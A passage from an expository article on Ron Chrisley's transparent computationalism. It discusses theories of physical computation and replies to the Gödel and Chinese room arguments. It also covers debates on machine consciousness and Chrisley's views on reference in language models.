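This is effectively the transparent reading, though without the name, and it makes Putnam's objection count against the formal theory rather than computationalism. In his 1998 commentary, Chrisley claimed that computationalism had an advantage over the dynamical approach. He argued that Putnam's trick would show that every object is every dynamical system, and that dynamicists had no known way to block it, whereas computationalists could appeal to discrete states and the causal transitions between them. It is not obvious why dynamicists couldn't appeal to causes as well, and Chrisley allowed that they might find an answer.

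### Adding meaning

Under Chrisley's 1994 requirements, a wall does not run every program, but it may still compute something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even on causal accounts, every physical system performs some computation. One example is the single-state automaton that Chrisley mentions. Causal accounts are therefore compatible with pancomputationalism.

By 2006 Chrisley wanted a stricter account. The view he preferred to pancomputationalism in *In defense of transparent computationalism* makes semantic properties, such as meaning, reference or truth, essential to computation. The summary of the talk does not include his argument, but the requirement would exclude a stone, whose states can cause one another but are not about anything.

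*Pancomputationalism* (2025) raises two other objections to pancomputationalism. If physical processes depended only on the computations they perform, reproducing a hurricane's computation in a model would produce a hurricane. Also, two different physical processes can carry out the same computation. These are good objections to the idea that the physical world is made of computation, but they do not apply to the more modest idea that everything computes something, which is the one a semantic requirement rules out.

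Shagrir defends such a requirement with an electrical gate that has two inputs and one output:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| low | low | low |
| low | high | high |
| high | low | high |
| high | high | high |

The gate computes OR if high voltage means "true", because the output is then true when either input is true. It computes AND if low voltage means "true", because the output is then true only when both inputs are. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir connects the gate to a robot arm with a pressure sensor on each side of its gripping surface. OR explains when the arm moves in an arrangement where high voltage stands for pressure, and AND explains it in one where low voltage does. The gate is physically the same in both, so Shagrir concludes that what its voltages represent determines what it computes.

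### Computation without meaning

Piccinini's mechanistic account of computation does not require representation. It defines a computing system as a mechanism whose purpose includes processing inputs by a rule that is sensitive only to certain differences between them, such as different voltage levels. A calculator therefore counts as a computing system whether or not its digits stand for numbers.

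Dewhurst, in *Rejecting the Received View*, accepts the implication that a gate like Shagrir's, considered purely as a computing device, computes neither AND nor OR. It turns some voltages into others, and people who want to call it an AND gate have to add the labels. He also accepts the stranger consequence that a chess computer and a machine for predicting the stock market would be performing the same computation if they had the same internal structure.

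Other mechanists want to settle the matter. Fresco and Miłkowski look for a mechanistic answer in *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet* (2019), and Piccinini allows that facts outside a system may help determine what it computes. Shagrir reports in *Review of Physical Computation* that Piccinini denies these facts have to be about meaning.

Frances Egan, whose 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation* prompted Shagrir's example, takes a similar line in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*. The two arms behave differently because of the voltages that reach the gate, and those are causal facts. Egan says that once we specify how the gate responds to each voltage, nothing is left for meaning to determine. She is right about the arm's movements, but the same causal facts fit two descriptions of the second arm. We can say that it moves when there is pressure on both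 sides, which is an AND, or that it stays still when pressure is missing on the left or on the right, which is an OR. Shagrir needs a reason to think that only one description is correct, and it isn't clear that a scientist who can predict every movement needs to choose. In *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, Copeland and Shagrir (2026) treat cases in which there is no fact of the matter as a subject in its own right.

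Maley raises another problem for Piccinini's mechanistic account, using the example of a lawn sprinkler that turns water pressure and nozzle position into a jet. The sprinkler follows a rule in Piccinini's broad sense, so the account needs another condition to exclude it as a computer. Piccinini requires computation to be medium-independent, which means roughly that the physical material doesn't matter. Maley argues that, depending on how this requirement is understood, either too many things compute or nobody can show that neurons compute without assuming it at the start. If Maley is right, Chrisley has some reason to look to meaning, though Maley grants that nobody has a complete theory of representation either.

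### Can computation explain meaning?

If a theory of computation requires meaning, then computation can hardly explain meaning, and Smith's conceptual criterion was meant to prevent this circularity. In a note to the 1994 paper, Chrisley reported a subtler version of this worry and credited it to Smith. An account of causation may have to consider what would have happened in similar circumstances, and which circumstances count as similar may depend on what someone has in mind. If so, even a causal account of computation would presuppose thought. Chrisley tentatively responded that computation might explain only some kinds of aboutness.

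The 2006 view makes the problem more direct. Müller (2025), in *Symbol grounding in computational systems*, avoids it by distinguishing levels. A computer has physical parts, these parts count as tokens of certain types, and the tokens may represent something. Müller holds that we can identify a token's type without mentioning meaning, so computation could exist before meaning and perhaps help to explain it, an option Chrisley has given up.

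He could still say that meaning comes from something other than computation, such as a system's causal links with its surroundings. The theory of computation would then include an account of meaning and explain how meaningful states lead to one another. Similarly, an economist can explain prices by trade in money, even if trade doesn't explain why a piece of paper is money. But on this view, computation would no longer explain how thoughts come to be about the world.

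It also fails if a machine's states have meaning only for its users, as Dewhurst believes. His example, adapted from Daniel Dennett, is a vending machine made for American quarters that also accepts Panamanian quarter-balboas, which have the same size, shape and weight. Which coin its internal state represents depends on things outside the machine, such as the country it is in, and Dewhurst infers that it depends on an observer. If so, Chrisley's semantic requirement would prove Searle right. But a machine can be in Panama whether or not anyone interprets it as being there. Dewhurst grants that the argument is only a beginning, and Chrisley has a natural reply in his emphasis on a system's surroundings.

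Another question is whether the meaning of a computational state is causally relevant. Chrisley's 1994 argument required computational states to cause one another, yet a gate responds to voltages and not to what they stand for. *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content* (2026) argues that the content of a state can be causally relevant even if computation is insensitive to it. If that is correct, the requirements of 1994 and 2006 are more compatible than they first appear.

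### A definite view and a neutral thesis

The transparent reading leaves open what the correct theory of computation is, while Chrisley says that the theory must include causes, surroundings and meaning. These positions are consistent. If the mechanists turn out to be right, Chrisley's 2006 view of computation is false, but the transparent reading may still be true. But any defence of computationalism that relies on computers having meaningful states depends on the case for including meaning in the theory.

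That case has to come from computers and not from minds; otherwise, the theories of the two would agree only because we defined them that way. Chrisley's causal requirement meets this condition, since the animated screen and the trajectory program are examples from computing. Smith's observation that we explain calculators by what their parts stand for also gives the semantic requirement some support from computing.

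The semantic requirement fits other machines less well. The roboticist Rodney Brooks rejected representations when he built mobile robots that act intelligently in real time. In 1998 Chrisley pointed out that their control systems are the same kind of system as digital computational ones. He suggested that it might be right to reserve "computation" for processes that involve representations, and to call the wider class "digital machines". But then a robot could run an ordinary program on an ordinary processor without computing anything. On the transparent reading, a theory of computation must above all fit the machines, so this should count against the semantic requirement unless the robot's states turn out to represent something.

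## Whether machines could think or feel

Arguments against thinking machines often start from something that computation cannot do or lacks, according to the standard theory. On the transparent reading, it matters whether real computers share that limitation. Chrisley argued in *New computationalism*, an October 2006 lecture at the University of Skövde, that this reading can save computationalism from several standard objections, including Gödel-style arguments and Searle's Chinese room.

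### The Gödel argument

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel shows that minds are not machines. The mathematician Roger Penrose has defended versions of the argument since 1989. It goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose some Turing machine can produce exactly the arithmetical statements that a certain mathematician can prove. Its outputs are then the theorems of a formal system F, which consists of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them.
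2. Gödel showed in 1931 how to construct an arithmetical statement G that is true exactly when F does not prove it. If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation, then F does not prove G, so G is true.
3. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true.
4. The mathematician can therefore prove something that F cannot, which contradicts the first step. The same reasoning applies to any other Turing machine.

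Lucas and Penrose's conclusion that minds do not compute also depends on the premise that computers can do only what Turing machines can do. Chrisley rejects this premise. According to *In defense of transparent computationalism*, Gödel-style arguments show that the Church–Turing thesis is false, not that AI is impossible. Dietrich could not say this, because on Dietrich's view "computationalists accept the Church-Turing thesis".

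Chrisley's wording is too strong, because the Church–Turing thesis concerns only procedures that a clerk could follow without insight. If the mathematician needs insight to see that G is true, the thesis is unaffected. The broader claim that no computer of any kind can do more than a Turing machine would have to be false instead. In 1939 Turing described an imaginary machine that could consult an "oracle" for answers no Turing machine can work out, but he said that the oracle could not be a machine. Nobody has built a computer known to do more than a Turing machine. Until someone does, a person who trusts the Gödel argument has no more reason to widen the notion of computation than to conclude that minds don't compute.

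The argument's third step also has a gap. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that too if it contains enough arithmetic. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. This is reasonable for a simple system, but F is supposed to match everything the mathematician can prove, and mathematicians make mistakes. Gottlob Frege published the first volume of a system for arithmetic in 1893 and learned from Bertrand Russell in 1902 that it contained a contradiction. Penrose later tried to avoid the problem by starting from our confidence that our mathematical methods are sound. Chalmers replied in 1995 that being certain of one's own soundness leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not one is a machine.

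Chrisley's Skövde lecture gives an example in which the people sitting down are numbered and everyone is asked, "Is the fifth sitting-down person's answer to this question not 'yes'?" People may say "yes" or stay silent. If the fifth person says "yes", that answer is wrong, but if the fifth person stays silent, "yes" would have been right. Someone standing up can correctly say "yes" for every number, while each seated person fails on the question about their own number. Standing up doesn't make anyone cleverer, since a seated person fails only because the question is about that person's own answer. A machine's failure to prove its own G may be no more significant.

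If the Gödel argument worked, Chrisley's response would allow for thinking machines of some new type. It would not help a laptop, since a Turing machine with enough tape can reproduce a laptop's calculations. But the laptop would lack only a particular mathematical ability. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, point out that objections of this type rule out consciousness only if the missing ability is essential to it. Many conscious people have never proved a theorem, which suggests that this ability is not essential.

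### The Chinese room

In 1980 John Searle imagined sitting in a room with a book of English instructions for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. Searle, who knows no Chinese, follows the instructions to match the characters by shape and pass out others in reply. The replies are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. He would be running a program for answering questions in Chinese, so he concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Searle later summarized the argument in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, writing that programs are purely formal and minds have content, so "the program by itself cannot constitute the mind".

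*Will We Ever Have Conscious Machines?* suggests that the person in the room could have a dictionary of all possible questions and their answers. That version is easier to dismiss because, as Chrisley had argued with the example of spacecraft trajectories, a lookup table is not the program whose answers it copies.

Chrisley granted in 1994 that a purely formal notion of computation is of no use to cognitive science, so he can accept Searle's point about formal programs and deny that it applies to computation. Whether this answers Searle depends on what Chrisley adds to the formal notion. Adding only causation changes little, because causation is already present in the Chinese room, where the characters on each slip cause Searle to write the reply.

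Connections to the world are more promising. In what Searle calls the robot reply, the program controls a robot with cameras and limbs. Searle answered that anyone who makes this reply concedes that thinking is more than handling formal symbols, and that the person inside would still be handling symbols without understanding them. The concession would be a problem for a defender of the opaque reading but not for Chrisley, who made it himself.

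Searle's other answer is harder to deal with. *From Maps to Metabolism*, by Mark Bishop and Slawomir Nasuto, supports it with an argument from Alexander Lerchner. A robot's sensors turn light or pressure into voltages, a converter turns the voltages into numbers, the program works on the numbers, and motors turn the results into movement. The program only handles numbers, so it is as cut off from the world as Searle in the room. But a similar description fits the brain. The visual cortex receives electrical pulses, not light, and we don't conclude that people cannot see. Bishop and Nasuto therefore have to show that the brain's pulses differ from the robot's numbers in a way that matters, and they look for this difference in the physical organization of living things.

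Adding meaning to the definition of computation does not settle the matter either. If the symbols in the room have no meaning apart from what the people outside give them, Chrisley can say that the room isn't really computing. Critics will then ask why any computer counts as computing. Things can also carry information without understanding it, as a tree's rings record its age without the tree knowing it. The richer notion of computation escapes Searle's argument as he stated it, which concerns only purely formal programs. But Chrisley still needs to explain how a machine could understand what its states are about.

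Searle said that "only a machine could think", meaning brains and anything else with equivalent causal powers. But he denied that a machine could think just because of its program.

### One computer, two programs

In 2006 Chrisley described another way AI could succeed, even if computationalism is false on both readings. Programming a computer changes it physically as well as functionally, so an artificial system might have a mind partly because of the program it is running.

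A laptop might stay cool while running a text editor but heat up while rendering video, because rendering makes its processor work harder. Heat is not a computational property, since a more efficient machine could render the same video and stay much cooler, but this laptop is still hot partly because of the program it is running.

Suppose that consciousness requires a particular pattern in an electromagnetic field, as some theories hold. One program might drive the laptop's circuits in a way that produces the pattern, while another might not. The laptop would then be conscious while running the first program but not the second. A different machine running the first program might never be conscious, because its circuits were laid out differently. Computation would not be enough for consciousness, but a programmer could still make this laptop conscious by loading the right software.

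In Skövde, Chrisley illustrated the idea with Bill Bigge's work at Sussex. He may have had in mind Bigge's "programmable springs", robot joints that become physically stiffer or looser when a different program is loaded.

A program can bring about only physical states that the hardware allows. It can change voltages, timing, heat and the movements of attached motors. It cannot turn silicon into carbon, rewire a fixed chip or make the chip take in nutrients and rebuild itself as living things do. If a mind requires any of those, programming the computer cannot give it one, although a program that controlled a factory might build a machine that had them. Searle could accept all of this, because the mind would depend partly on the hardware's causal powers. Chrisley's argument refutes only the claim that, if computationalism is false, programming a computer could never give it a mind.

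### Rules that never run

The physical difference a program makes also matters in Chrisley's dispute with Bishop about consciousness. Chrisley described it in *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*, a 2006 talk in Tucson.

Suppose a robot is programmed to stop at red lights and go at green ones. On one trip it meets only green lights. Someone then deletes the rule for red and repeats the trip exactly. The robot does the same things, and the same parts of its circuits are active in the same way. But it no longer performs the same computation, because it would not have stopped at a red light. If computation determines experience, deleting the rule might change what the trip was like for the robot, even though nothing different happened on the trip. Bishop concludes from cases like this that a causal theory of computation is incompatible with physicalism, the view that physical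 facts determine everything else.

Chrisley replies that if two computational states would do different things, they must also differ in some actual respect. In the robot's case, the memory that held the deleted rule now holds something else. Physical explanations also routinely refer to what would happen. A glass sitting on a shelf is fragile, for example, because it would break if it fell. If Bishop's argument worked, it would also show that computational states could not even explain what computers do.

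This answers the objection about physicalism, but it still seems odd that idle memory could affect an experience. Chrisley finds some support in Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë's sensorimotor theory of perception. On this theory, seeing a tomato as round involves expecting how it would look from another side, even if you never move, and the experience would change without that expectation. That makes sense for expectations about what is in view, but it is less clear why a rule about red lights should affect the experience of a green one. If Chrisley is right, researchers who look for the basis of an experience only in brain activity at the time may miss part of it.

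### Four roles for AI in consciousness

Chrisley's *Philosophical foundations of artificial consciousness* (2008) argues that AI could contribute to artificial consciousness without being sufficient for consciousness. It therefore rejects the common view that artificial consciousness is hopeless in theory because AI cannot explain or reproduce experience and no other approach looks better. The abstract names four ways AI might contribute: prosthetic, discriminative, practically necessary and "lagom" artificial consciousness. It defines only the last, as "necessary-but-not-sufficient" (*lagom* is Swedish for "just the right amount"). For example, a conscious machine might need both the right program and a living body. The meanings given here for the other three are inferred from their names and from Chrisley's related work.

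A prosthetic system would presumably contribute to the experience of someone who is already conscious. A cochlear implant processes sound and helps a deaf person hear, but the implant itself doesn't hear. Chrisley (2013), in *The Construction of Light*, similarly contrasted "prosthetic AI" with artificial general intelligence. He listed that contrast alongside a claim about a well-known thought experiment, in which a man named Otto has memory loss and relies on a notebook to find his way around. The claim is that Otto's beliefs are not in the notebook.

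A discriminative account would explain what makes one experience different from another without explaining why there is any experience at all. Chrisley used a "discriminative theory" of vision in work with a robot called SEER-3, which forms expectations about what input it would receive if it moved in various ways. Researchers can display these expectations as they change, and so specify an experience that is hard to describe in words. Chrisley calls this synthetic phenomenology. The robot need not be conscious, since it can serve as a model of someone else's experience.

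AI would be practically necessary for machine consciousness if nobody could build a conscious machine without it, even if consciousness does not consist of computation. Similarly, some fighter jets are too unstable to fly without a computer constantly adjusting their control surfaces, but flying is not a kind of computing.

Only the practically necessary and lagom options describe a way to build a machine that feels. Both leave engineers to find out what else the machine needs, which is now the main point of dispute.

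### Computational functionalism and the biological view

Computational functionalism is the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness. Campero and colleagues show that whether this view is true doesn't settle whether digital machines can be conscious. A functionalist may think that the right computation must be analog, which would exclude ordinary digital hardware. And someone who rejects functionalism may think that digital machines can be conscious if their hardware meets a further, non-computational condition, as in the case of a laptop with the right electromagnetic field.

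Campero and colleagues sort 14 objections by whether they concern a system's inputs and outputs, its algorithm or its physical make-up. They also separate objections to functionalism from claims that digital consciousness is impractical or impossible. Their discussion of algorithms comes close to Chrisley's distinction. Standard theory defines an algorithm purely by its changes of state, so anyone who thinks physical timing matters to consciousness breaks with the "letter" of computational functionalism, but may keep to its spirit by adopting a richer idea of computation.

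The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that any such revision will be enough. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. An algorithm requires only that its steps occur in the right order, even if a million years pass between them, whereas experience flows continuously. He also argues that brains, unlike computers, have no clear division between software and hardware, since what a neuron does is tied to the processes that keep it alive. On his account, the brain constantly predicts and regulates things like heartbeat and temperature to keep the organism alive, and emotions and moods are how that regulation feels from the inside.

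Chrisley's transparent and opaque readings are about cognition, but functionalism about consciousness divides in the same way, and some of Seth's arguments count against only one version. Insofar as his argument about time concerns exact timing, it threatens only the opaque version, because many real computers also depend on their timing. If experience must be strictly continuous, the transparent version survives only if the best theory of computation covers analog machines. Seth's argument about software and hardware is a more serious threat to the transparent version, because programs can easily be moved between real computers, not only between the machines in Turing's theory. This argument would be somewhat weaker if engineers came to rely on chips whose learned settings worked on no other chip.

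The argument from life threatens both versions. Computers work without metabolizing, so a better theory of them is unlikely to include metabolism. If Seth is right that feeling requires life, computation alone is not enough for feeling, however we understand computation, though a program could still be one of the things a conscious machine needs. According to *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, he is open to consciousness in AI systems that are "in some relevant sense alive". But his argument has a gap, because all the clearly conscious beings we know of are alive, and it is hard to tell from them whether consciousness requires life or just happened to arise in living things on Earth.

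Bishop and Nasuto reach a similar view, which they call non-computational physicalism, in *From Maps to Metabolism*. They hold that consciousness depends on how certain physical systems organize and maintain themselves, which artificial systems might also come to do. They compare a computational description to a map. A program that predicts a storm doesn't make anyone wet, and they think a program that models a mind likewise need not produce one. This argument counts against the opaque version, which identifies a mind with an abstract structure. It is less decisive against the transparent version, because a computer that models addition really does add, and the dispute is over whether thinking is more like addition or a storm.

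Their other objection is that computation depends on an observer. Whether a creature is in pain can't depend on an observer, so this objection would count against both versions if it held for every possible theory of computation.

### Chrisley on language models

In *Generative AI and Mental Imagery*, Chrisley (2024) discussed a proposal to credit GPT-4o with mental imagery if it falls for optical illusions. He considered this test too weak, because it may show only that the system is sensitive to patterns. He wanted evidence of human-level reasoning with images that we could not explain without imagery. One classic test asks people to imagine a capital D, turn it a quarter-turn to the left, put a J underneath and say what the result looks like (an umbrella). These conditions would apply to any kind of machine and do not require it to be alive.

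In *Can GPTs be more than Stochastic Parrots*, Chrisley (2025) argued that modifying language models to give them genuine linguistic understanding would succeed only if it made them full agents and subjects, which he doubted would happen soon. He proposed asking instead whether the way a model produces its text supports what the text is supposed to mean. In particular, referring to an individual object or event requires the right flow of information, which he thinks current systems often lack.

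For example, a chatbot may tell a customer, "Your parcel left the depot this morning." If it got this from the courier's tracking record, information about that parcel shaped the sentence. If it only produced a likely reply, no such information did, even if the parcel did leave this morning. Chrisley suggests using language models only for what they can properly say, or connecting them to better sources of information. Linking the chatbot to the tracking record would give it a better source but would not make it a subject. A printed railway timetable can likewise refer to the 9:15 to Brighton without understanding anything.
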